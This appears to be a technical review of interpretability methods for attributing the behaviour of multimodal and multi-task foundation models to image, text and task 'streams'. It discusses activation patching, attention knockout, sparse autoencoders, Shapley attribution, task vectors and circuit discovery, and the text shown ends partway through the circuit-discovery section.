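# Separating entangled reasoning streams in multi-task and multi-modal foundation models

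## Why shared layers make behaviour hard to attribute

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and used for many purposes. It uses the same weights to translate, summarise and write code, and many recent models also use them to answer questions about pictures or choose a robot's next movement. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass every input through a stack of layers with the same design. Sharing layers is efficient, but it makes a particular answer hard to explain. When a model answers a question about a photograph, the same layers process both the question and the photograph, and no part of the architecture is designated for vision or arithmetic.

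A reasoning stream, or stream, is a chain of intermediate computation that serves one task or carries evidence from one modality. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or robot actions. Most work on separating streams is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and internal activations produce its behaviour. Researchers need access to those weights and activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models of about 12 billion parameters or fewer. The results may not hold for the much larger commercial systems.

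### One set of layers for every input

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a vector and then revises that vector layer by layer; the vector at one layer and one position in the sequence is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the revision at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a normalisation step) as

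$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The hidden state at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks (the "MLP" in the formula) have added so far. Papers call this running total the "residual stream", which is a different use of "stream" from the reasoning streams in this report. A researcher who records a run can list each block's contribution exactly, but the list doesn't show which contributions belong to which task or modality, because every block computes its contribution from the mixed total it receives.

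Attention blocks move information between positions. Each position produces a query, a key and a value vector. For each position, the model compares the query with the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the hidden state. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A feed-forward block processes each position separately, using only the information already there. So if a question and a picture occupy different positions, the model can combine information from them only through attention.

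A model also runs the same heads and feed-forward blocks for different tasks, such as translating "sea" into French and giving the opposite of "cold". Only the activations differ. The architecture diagram doesn't show whether the two tasks depend on the same components or on separate components in the same layers.

### How images get in

In an adapter model, a bridge module passes vectors from a separate image encoder to a language model. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the encoder is a model such as CLIP and the bridge is often just a few feed-forward layers. Developers train the bridge on pairs of images and texts. Its output vectors are placed next to the text in the language model's input sequence. The positions holding these vectors are image positions, and the rest are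 text positions.

A native multimodal model learns from images and text in one sequence from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) stresses that the two modalities share parameters throughout training, whereas an adapter model aligns them afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) uses a native model with no image encoder. The model resizes each image to 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and passes each patch through a single linear projection, giving 256 positions per image. Other models turn image pieces into discrete tokens and add them to the text vocabulary. *FuseLIP* (2025) does this for an embedding model, and Chameleon does it for a generative one.

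Researchers use the terms for multimodal architectures inconsistently. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) count a model with separate encoders as native if these feed a joint multimodal backbone, so Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 both qualify. They reserve "early fusion" for designs without independent encoders. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses the term in nearly the opposite way, for models that have a pre-trained encoder. If every model with a separate image encoder counts as an adapter model, then Qwen3-VL is one, and so are most of the models that interpretability researchers have studied. An and colleagues call encoder-based fusion the dominant approach to image understanding.

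The same layer number may mark different stages of processing for images and text. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image vectors in encoder-based models enter the language model already organised by meaning, while text vectors acquire their meaning gradually. In nearest-neighbour searches, text tokens matched spelling variants and unrelated tokens rather than synonyms. The paper also relies on an earlier finding by Krojer and colleagues that image vectors at layer zero resemble the text states of late layers. It says these results "prove" the point, but neighbour searches cannot prove it. If the pattern does hold, comparing image and text at the same early layer means comparing image vectors that are almost fully processed with text vectors that have barely been processed. Some of the image processing has also already happened in the encoder, outside the layers that most studies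 inspect.

The order of the inputs also affects how they mix. A model that generates text from left to right has a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the image comes before the question, image positions "cannot benefit from textual cues that appear later" (*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, 2026). Text positions can still draw on the image, so information flows only from image to text. FuseLIP has no such mask, so the question can reach the image positions from the first layer on.

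### Three meanings of "stream"

In a paper, "visual stream" may refer to whatever sits at the image positions, to the information that came from the image (wherever it now is), or to the components that do the visual work. Authors easily switch between these meanings, which define the stream by position, origin and function, because the first two coincide at the input, where everything at an image position came from the image and nothing at a text position did. After one round of attention, they are no longer guaranteed to coincide. The definition by function never matched either of the others, since a single head operates on all positions.

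The standard way to see the difference is patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one recorded from another run and checking how the output changes. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) built pairs of examples with the same question but different images and different correct answers, and kept only pairs where the model got both right. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image and, at every layer, overwrote the hidden states at the text positions with those from the other image's run, except at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The image positions then held evidence for one answer while the patched text positions held evidence for the other.

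For natural photographs, 96.7% of answers followed the image positions when the question was about which object the picture shows, and 91.4% followed the text positions when it was about the spatial relation between two objects. The words of the question had not changed in either case, so the text positions were contributing evidence from a picture. Salazar and colleagues describe object identity as preserved in the "visual stream" and spatial relations as passing through the "text stream". These terms are correct as descriptions of the positions that carry the information. A reader who takes them to mean where the information came from will conclude that the model answers spatial questions without the picture, which is close to the opposite of the finding.

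Patching one layer at a time shows the handover. Take the probability that the model gives to the other image's answer, and call it $p_0$ in the untouched original run, $p_1$ in the other image's own run, and $p$ after the patch. The restoration score that Salazar and colleagues use is

$$\frac{p - p_0}{p_1 - p_0},$$

so 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it carried the answer over completely. On spatial relations, patches at image positions worked in the early layers and stopped working after the middle ones, by which time patches at text positions had taken over.

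Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found a less clear division. The models they tested receive an image of a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour and a list of compatible items, and must pick a set that satisfies every constraint. The researchers made one wrong card look attractive, collected cases where this caused a wrong answer, and patched in states from the run on the unaltered grid. They report the difference in the share of valid answers between this patch and a control patch from an unrelated grid. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards, patching the image positions gave a difference of 0.960 at block 0 (a block is one layer) and 0.374 at block 24, about two-thirds of the way up. Patching the text positions gave no difference at the earliest blocks and 0.364 at block 24. Patching all positions at block 24 gave 0.879.

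That last figure exceeds the sum of the two partial ones, and the same happens with eight cards (0.670 against 0.300 and 0.220). Dai and colleagues report these results under the heading "Position Is Not Information Modality". The partial figures are not shares of the evidence, because when only one group of positions receives the good states, the other group still holds the misleading ones, and the two compete.

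None of this shows what the model's individual components do. Salazar and colleagues say that their analysis works on groups of positions and leaves individual heads and feed-forward blocks to later work. To make a claim about components, researchers propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components said to carry out one task. They judge a circuit by its faithfulness, roughly how much of the full model's performance remains when only the circuit is left working. In early 2025 Lin and colleagues still listed extracting task circuits from multimodal models as an open problem, and they left unified image-and-text models out of their survey because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them.

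### When directions overlap

Another approach is to look for image evidence inside a single hidden state instead of relying on positions. This approach usually assumes that a property corresponds to a feature, which is a direction in the space of hidden states, and that a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. The dot product of the hidden state with a feature's direction then estimates the feature's strength. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples.

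Take two dimensions. Let an image feature point along $a = (1, 0)$ and a text feature along $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. A model that stores the image feature at strength 2 and the text feature at strength 1 has the hidden state

$$2a + 1b = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

The reading along $a$ is 2.6, but the true strength of the image feature is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the text feature. The reading along $b$ is 2.2, more than double the text feature's true strength of 1. With no image feature, the reading along $a$ would still be 0.6.

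Ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an uninformative value, has the same problem. Ablating everything along $a$ changes the hidden state to $(0, 0.8)$, whose reading along $b$ is 0.64. That is below the text feature's true strength, so a later drop in performance on a text task might come from damage to the text feature and have nothing to do with the image.

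If both directions are known, the two readings give two equations that can be solved for the coefficients, 2 and 1. With more features than dimensions, the solution is no longer unique. For example, if a third feature lies along $c = (0, 1)$, then $2a + 1b$ and $2.6a + 0.8c$ are the same hidden state, and measuring that vector alone cannot show which combination produced it.

Superposition means storing more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps should be much smaller than 0.6, but many small overlaps can add up. It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons arise even when there are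 enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the list of features anyway. An encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per entry in the list. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

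where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises the total of the strengths, so that only a few features are active at once, and this is the sparsity. In the toy case the penalty prefers $2a + 1b$, with a total of 3, to $2.6a + 0.8c$, with 3.4. It would prefer it just as much if the model had actually written $2.6a + 0.8c$. The penalty is a bet on economy, and whether the model makes use of a recovered feature is something to test by changing the feature and watching the output.

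Probes have much the same limitation. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to read a property from hidden states. A good score shows that the property can be recovered at that layer, but not whether the model uses it. If the directions representing two properties overlap, or the properties are correlated in the training data, the probe may be detecting the other property instead.

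### Used, needed and sufficient

Researchers can also use an attention knockout, which blocks attention between two groups of positions by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity. The corresponding weights become zero, so no information passes directly between the groups. If information from the image reaches the answer through a certain connection, blocking that connection should make the model's answers worse.

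Studies that relied on this idea disagreed about how image information reaches the output. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 got noticeably worse at identifying an object when the final position could no longer attend to the object's image positions in the middle and late layers, which suggests a direct route. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model still reached an F1 score of 0.4 (a combined measure of precision and recall) when its generated tokens could not attend to the image, but it failed completely when the question's positions could not. This suggests that the information passes through the text.

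Salazar and colleagues ran knockouts and patching on the same tasks, and the combined results explain much of the disagreement. The knockout columns below give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the block applies at all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Images and task | Answers that follow patched text positions | Image to final position blocked | Image to text positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
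| Synthetic, recognition | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Synthetic, relations | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Synthetic, localisation | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Natural, recognition | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Natural, relations | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Natural, localisation | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

In natural-image recognition, cutting the direct connection from the image positions to the answer does not reduce accuracy, even though patching indicates that the answer comes straight from those positions. The information can also reach the answer through the text positions. When the researchers gave the model random noise as an image and inserted text-position states from a run on the real picture, the model still named the object in 81.9% of natural cases and in all synthetic ones.

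Whether a model uses a route, whether it needs that route, and whether the route would be sufficient are separate questions that require different tests. Paired patching gives evidence about use, and knockout gives evidence about need. Inserting states into an otherwise uninformative run tests whether those states are sufficient. A knockout that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model was not using the connection, because removing the connection may have shifted the computation to a backup route.

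The zeros may hide a good deal of damage, because accuracy is based on the highest-scoring option within a set of valid answers and doesn't change as long as the right option stays on top. Salazar and colleagues also left the prompt's special tokens unblocked, and image information may have travelled through those. They suggest this as a reason why blocking the text positions from the final position lowered accuracy on natural relations by only 1.5 points, while blocking the step before it lowered accuracy by 34.9 points.

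Localisation, where the model says which part of the picture an object is in, is hard to reconcile with the idea that each task has one route. The answer always follows the image positions on synthetic shapes but mostly follows the text positions on photographs, even though the type of question is the same and only the pictures differ.

### Two sources and one bit

It is tempting to ask for a single number instead: how much of this answer is due to the image, and how much to the text? The best-known recipe is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) sets out the general formula and the property that makes it attractive, namely that the contributions add up to the total. With two sources, and $v$ for the information in bits that a set of sources carries about the answer, source 1 receives

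$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big].$$

The first bracket is what the source contributes on its own, and the second is what it adds once the other source is present.

Now consider two situations. In one, a picture shows a red or a blue square, a caption says "red" or "blue", each by an independent coin toss, and the question is whether they disagree. The answer is the exclusive-or of two bits. Neither source alone is any help, and together they settle it. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this as the canonical case of synergistic information, which only the two sources together carry. So $v(1) = v(2) = 0$ and $v(1,2) = 1$, and the picture gets

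$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In the other situation the caption always matches the picture and the question is simply which colour it is. Both sources are copies of the answer. This is redundant information, which each source carries in full. Here $v(1) = v(2) = v(1,2) = 1$, and the picture gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The Shapley value gives half the credit to the picture and half to the caption in both the matching task and the disagreement task. Yet one can delete either source in the matching task without losing accuracy, while deleting either one in the disagreement task reduces accuracy to chance. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) uses the same pair of one-bit cases to show that a finer decomposition should return one bit of synergy for the disagreement task (exclusive-or), one bit of common information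 for the matching task (copies), and zero for everything else. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains why the Shapley value doesn't separate the two cases. With two sources, each one's value is its unique part (what only that source carries) plus half the redundancy and half the synergy.

The two brackets are 0 and 1 for the exclusive-or and 1 and 0 for the copies, but the last step, averaging, removes this distinction. So a study that reports both how well a model does with the image alone and how much performance it loses without the image preserves information that a single percentage omits. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), which credits the scheme to Williams and Beer (2010), explains that a full separation into redundant, unique and synergistic parts also requires a definition of at least one of the parts, because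 subtracting ordinary information measures from one another cannot produce it.

The same problem occurs inside the network. In Salazar and colleagues' recognition task, the direct route and the text route behave like the two copies because each can supply the object's identity, so removing one doesn't reduce performance. If the model had needed to combine information from both routes, removing either would have severely reduced performance.

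### What attribution is for

Separating reasoning streams can help find the cause of a failure. In Dai and colleagues' card task, Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but only 19.75% of its selections from eight cards met all the constraints. Giving it the same facts as text raised the figure to 33.50%, so vision accounted for only part of the failure, though someone who saw only the final answers might have blamed vision for all of it.

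The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B allows a tighter check. Of the 400 eight-card grids there were 362 where it answered every question about individual cards correctly with the whole grid in view. On those 362, just 5.80% of its selections were valid. Nor did the trouble lie mainly in finding cards and naming them. Across four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, picking out three cards by description succeeded in 65.75% to 97.50% of cases, against 5.75% to 12.50% for the real task. (Separate questions trigger separate computations, as Dai and colleagues point out, so a model may read a card correctly when asked about it and still lose the fact while choosing.)

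Dai and colleagues then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. With eight cards, the probes predicted to some extent whether a given card belonged to the right selection, scoring 0.685 to 0.729 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.521 to 0.611 when predicting whether the model was about to answer correctly. On the four-card task, patching every prompt position in Qwen2.5-VL-3B rescued 87.88% of the selected failures at block 24 and 3.03% at block 27. Dai and colleagues treat this boundary as a property of the intervention, the last point at which good states still help, and the mistake may have begun much earlier. The diagnosis still helps in choosing what to fix, because a better image encoder will not do much for a model that reads the cards perfectly well and then combines them badly.

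The other use is checking whether a model used the evidence it cites. A model may write that it can see a cat to the left of the dog when it has only guessed. A simple test is to remove the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 85.1% of the natural spatial-relation questions correctly with images and 26.4% without them, so most of its correct answers on that set depend on the picture. But if a caption repeats what the picture shows, the model can still answer correctly when the picture is removed, whether or not it normally relies on the picture. Barez and colleagues note that methods that score each input's influence identify which inputs matter without showing how the model processes them, and that different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

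Swapping in a picture that contradicts the caption is more informative, because the answer must follow either the picture or the caption. However, the model may rarely encounter such conflicts, and it may behave differently when the sources agree.

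## Task vectors: several tasks at once, and one task across modalities

A prompt can also leave open which task the model should do. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "Greece → Athens, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", a model will usually continue with "Cairo". If half of the examples name the continent instead, "Africa" is just as good an answer. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models mixed prompts like this and found that the models assigned substantial probability to the answers to several tasks at once.

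They call this "task superposition", which is distinct from the superposition of features in a hidden state. It is a claim about the model's output, and it is hard to work out what it implies about the model's internal computation.

### Mixed prompts

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks:

- adding two numbers and giving the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish
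- giving a country's capital, its continent or its name in capital letters
- copying the first of two numbers, copying the second or adding them
- giving the first or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case

Each prompt had 20 examples of every task in random order, followed by a query. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, where an even split would be 0.25 each. In all four sets, every model gave at least two tasks, though not always all of them, a median probability well above zero. Every model gave the last-letter answers almost no probability, and GPT-3.5 strongly favoured capitals in the country set.

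Xiong and colleagues score a longer answer, such as "cent soixante-quatorze", by multiplying the probability of its first token by the probability of each later token given the ones before it. Only the first probability comes from the hidden state that all the tasks share. To get the second, you have to feed the model the first token, which may already settle the language. So the claim that several tasks run in one pass strictly applies only to the first token. They report that after the first token models tend to stick to one task, which they call "generation collapse" and treat as a limitation. Within a single answer this is hardly surprising, since a number that starts with "cent" is unlikely to continue in English.

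To see how closely the output follows the mixture, they trained a GPT-2 model of about 86 million parameters from scratch on eight tasks. Each task was to return the character at a fixed position in a string, from the first to the eighth, and each training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of the second-character and sixth-character tasks. When the mixture was even, the model gave each of the two answers a probability of roughly 0.5, and the probabilities shifted as the proportions changed. A similar model trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 behaved similarly.

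Xiong and colleagues offer a rough formula for this:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose that 36 of 60 examples fit task A and 24 fit task B. If the model treats all the examples as coming from one task, with a one-in-ten chance that any example shows the other task's answer, the odds in favour of A are $9^{36-24} = 9^{12}$, or about 280 billion to one. An output split 60/40 between the tasks looks more like the result of averaging over examples, or of treating each example as having its own randomly chosen task. Neither requires the model to carry out both tasks separately.

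On a set of six arithmetic tasks, larger models in the Qwen-1.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) generally had more correct answers among their six most likely outputs. This is a lenient test of doing six tasks at once, because an answer can rank in the top six with very little probability.

### A transformer built to do it

Xiong and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run several tasks side by side. They built one with seven layers and, in each layer, one attention head per task. For task $i$, which computes a function $g_i$, the network checks every example by taking the distance $\lVert g_i(x) - y \rVert_1$ between the answer the task would give and the answer shown. It converts a distance near zero into a 1 and a large distance into a 0. The average of these values is $p_i$, the proportion of examples that fit the task. The network then computes $g_i$ for the query and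 multiplies the result by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - 2p_i}}.$$

This weight is exactly $p_i$ when half of the examples fit the task. It is 0.27 for a task with no examples at all and 0.73 for a task with all of them, so the weighting is quite crude at the ends. (Xiong and colleagues note that a more accurate multiplication is possible.)

The construction is designed to give each task a separate stream, with its own heads and its own block of the hidden state. The feed-forward weights are block-diagonal, so no information passes between tasks until the last step combines their answers. The theorem shows that the architecture allows parallel streams, but Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training produces them.

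### Vectors between vectors

For evidence from a trained model, they turned to task vectors. A task vector is a hidden state, taken from a prompt with examples, that makes the model perform the task when inserted into another run. Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced the method in 2023, and Xiong and colleagues applied it to Llama-3 8B as follows:

1. Write 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of one task and then a query such as "37@52=".
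2. Record the hidden state at the final "=" in every layer, and average it over the prompts.
3. Run the model on a new query with no examples, and overwrite the hidden state at "=" with the average from one layer.
4. Repeat this for 100 queries at each layer, and keep the vector from the layer with the highest accuracy.

The best layer was 14 for copying and adding, and 19 for translating numbers into French, German and Italian, out of 32.

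They then extracted vectors from mixed prompts and plotted all the vectors on two axes chosen by linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Prompts that were half French and half German landed roughly on the line between the French and German vectors, and prompts with equal numbers of all three landed near the middle. The plot is suggestive, but it can't show displacement at right angles to those two axes.

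Inserting a blend is a stronger test. For two task vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$, Xiong and colleagues inserted

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1 - \lambda) V_2$$

and varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The output moved from one task's answers to the other's, with both getting some probability in between. However, irrelevant outputs got more probability than they did with real mixed prompts, and the answers followed $\lambda$ less linearly. For German and Italian, the two correct answers were still usually the top two, even though the irrelevant outputs added up to a lot. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending is enough to produce the effect but does not fully explain it.

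Even a perfect match would leave the number of computations open. Imagine that for a given query the later layers just multiply the inserted vector by a matrix $W$. Then

$$W\big(\lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda) V_2\big) = \lambda W V_1 + (1-\lambda) W V_2.$$

The two sides are the same calculation, even though the right-hand side looks like two tasks running in parallel and the left-hand side looks like one operation on a blended instruction. Real layers aren't linear, so the toy case shows only that a blended vector with a blended output is compatible with a single shared mechanism. A component whose ablation removes the Italian answer but leaves the German one intact would be evidence for two mechanisms. Researchers look for this kind of evidence when they compare the circuits of different tasks.

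Later work gives more ordinary reasons for a vector to sit between two others. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of one die drawn from a fixed set of biased dice. After $t$ rolls, the hidden state was approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

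where $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that point, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative, add up to one and stay close to the probability that die $k$ produced the rolls so far. Only one die produces each sequence. A hidden state halfway between two dice means that the evidence hasn't yet settled which one it was, and as the sequence gets longer the hidden state moves to a single task vector.

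Yan and colleagues also found that, in an instruction-tuned language model inferring a persona, the weights behaved like accumulating evidence. This account failed on sequences with a hidden string of balanced brackets, where no short summary of the context is enough, and the usual ways of finding task vectors failed there too. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures instead that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, a mixed prompt gives an intermediate vector because the model has averaged mixed examples.

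### From text examples to a picture

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) tests whether the vector that represents a task is the same when the examples are pictures instead of text. It uses six tasks: naming a country's capital, its currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for its young, a food's colour, and its flavour. A text example pairs "Greece" with "Athens", and an image example replaces the country's name with a picture such as its flag.

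They gave the model five text examples and recorded the hidden state at the delimiter just before an answer. Then they ran the model on a picture with no examples or instruction, and replaced the hidden state at the matching position and layer with the recorded one. They chose the layer for each model on 30 validation items and tested on 100 others, counting an answer as correct if its first token matched the label. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 are adapter models, and Mantis-Fuyu is a native multimodal model. The figures are average accuracies over the six tasks, with a picture as the query.

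| What the model receives | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task information | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Vector from text examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

(LLaVA-v1.5 cannot learn from image examples, and always giving the most common answer would score 0.14.)

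A vector from text carries task information that works on pictures. With the capital vector, Idefics2 named the right city for 61% of the country pictures, and with the currency vector it named the right currency for 40%. Both tasks used the same weights, so a task can have one identifiable direction while sharing the layers that carry it out with other tasks.

The evidence that the text vector beats image examples is weaker than the averages suggest. In Idefics2, its average lead of 0.51 to 0.43 comes from one task, naming an animal's young, where the text vector scored 0.62 and image examples scored 0.12. On the other five tasks, image examples scored slightly higher, 0.49 to 0.48. In LLaVA-v1.5, the text vector did no better than the most common answer on animal young (0.18) or food flavour (0.31), so those two scores are no evidence that the model applied the task to the picture.

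Text examples in the prompt are also a weak baseline, because the models often described the picture or repeated the input instead of following the pattern. When Luo and colleagues took three tasks from a visual question-answering dataset and used detailed image descriptions as text examples, the score for ordinary prompting of Idefics2 rose to 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the inserted vector. The large gap in the main experiment therefore depends a good deal on how the examples are written.

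In the most informative experiment, Luo and colleagues took task vectors from the language models on which LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 are based, before any training on images, and inserted them into the vision-language models. Accuracy on images was 0.37 and 0.52 respectively, slightly better than with the vision-language models' own vectors. The cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors was 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The shared direction in these adapter models therefore seems to be largely inherited from the language model. Consistent with this, *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports that reasoning vectors extracted from text-only problems slightly raised average scores on three multimodal benchmarks, from 66.6 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8 to 69.0 for InternVL2.5.

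### How general the direction is

Luo and colleagues describe the task vector as invariant to both modality and format, but their text and image examples shared one template, so the main experiment varied the modality and not the layout. They did find that vectors from written instructions also work on images, and that averaging them with vectors from examples works even better. However, two vectors can have similar effects without being identical or coming from the same components.

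In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked at the components directly using function vectors, which are closely related to task vectors. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that do most to restore the right answer when patched into a prompt with uninformative examples or instructions, whereas a task vector uses the whole hidden state. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions shared only 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

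Changing the prompt format has a similar effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for one concept, such as "opposite", were nearly orthogonal when extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They also tested mixed prompts, with three examples of opposites followed by two of translation into French. For "salty", Llama-3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French word and 2% to "sweet". Adding a function vector from open-ended English examples of opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the beginnings of French opposites more likely, while the one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

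A different set of heads, chosen because their outputs grouped prompts by concept across formats, gave vectors that raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format the vectors came from. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads of one kind and the top 20 of the other had between zero and four heads in common. So these models have a fairly format-independent representation of the concept, but it is mostly outside the heads that contribute most to the answer.

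This doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues' transfer result, because their vectors are whole hidden states, which could contain contributions from both kinds of head. But it does mean that whether each task has one direction depends on how a researcher extracts it. The direction may also contain information unrelated to the task, since *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally occurring task vectors are often weak and mixed with information from the query. Image and text could also have separate circuits even if one direction works for both, as the title of *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) suggests.

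Models also do not always do on their own what an inserted vector can make them do. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) asked models to name the odd one out in a set of objects, after examples that showed whether shape or colour mattered. With four examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.4% when everything was in text and 63.6% when the objects were in pictures. Without examples, it scored 38.8% with text and 45.2% with pictures, so the pictures alone were not the obstacle. In the middle layers, the labels of the examples attended to the correct objects, even in runs that ended in a wrong answer. But the final position of the query hardly attended to those labels or objects until later layers, when the link between label and object had become unreliable.

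Wang and Li tested the importance of this attention by spreading it evenly over the image positions. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, about its level without examples. In Gemma-3-27B it fell to zero, far below the model's 48.0% without examples, so the intervention must have disrupted more than the use of the examples. Still, the attention patterns fit with Luo and colleagues' finding that the same text examples helped less in the prompt than as an inserted vector. A model can form a usable representation of a task and then fail to apply it to the query.

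## Comparing the circuits of different tasks

A task vector can switch a model from one task to another, but it doesn't identify the components that perform the new task. To find those, researchers look for circuits. If a model had a separate reasoning stream for each task, the circuits for addition and for science questions would contain different components, and ablating one circuit wouldn't affect performance on the other task. Researchers have tested both predictions on text tasks in open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the results depend heavily on what they count as a component.

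### From pairs of prompts to a circuit

Circuit discovery starts with a graph of the model, and a circuit is a small part of that graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. The graph for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges, and the graph for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a million. Attribution graphs instead use features from transcoders as nodes. Transcoders are sparse networks trained to imitate feed-forward blocks.

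The next step is to write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt requires the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt keeps the format but changes the information that determines the answer. The most widely used task is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) corrupts this prompt by replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name, so the sentence no longer rules out John. For addition, it replaces "10 + 50 =" with another sum, such as "27 + 13 =". Components that only process the format should behave much the same in both runs, so the comparison largely cancels them out.

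Patching one component at a time would measure each component's effect, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $a_c(x)$ be the output of component $c$ on the clean prompt, $a_c(x')$ its output on the corrupted one, and $L$ the log-probability of the correct answer. The estimated effect of patching $c$ is

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

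which is the change in the component's output times the rate at which $L$ responds to it. This goes wrong where $L$ has levelled off. Suppose that $L = \min(a, 1)$, with $a = 2$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so the component gets a score of zero.

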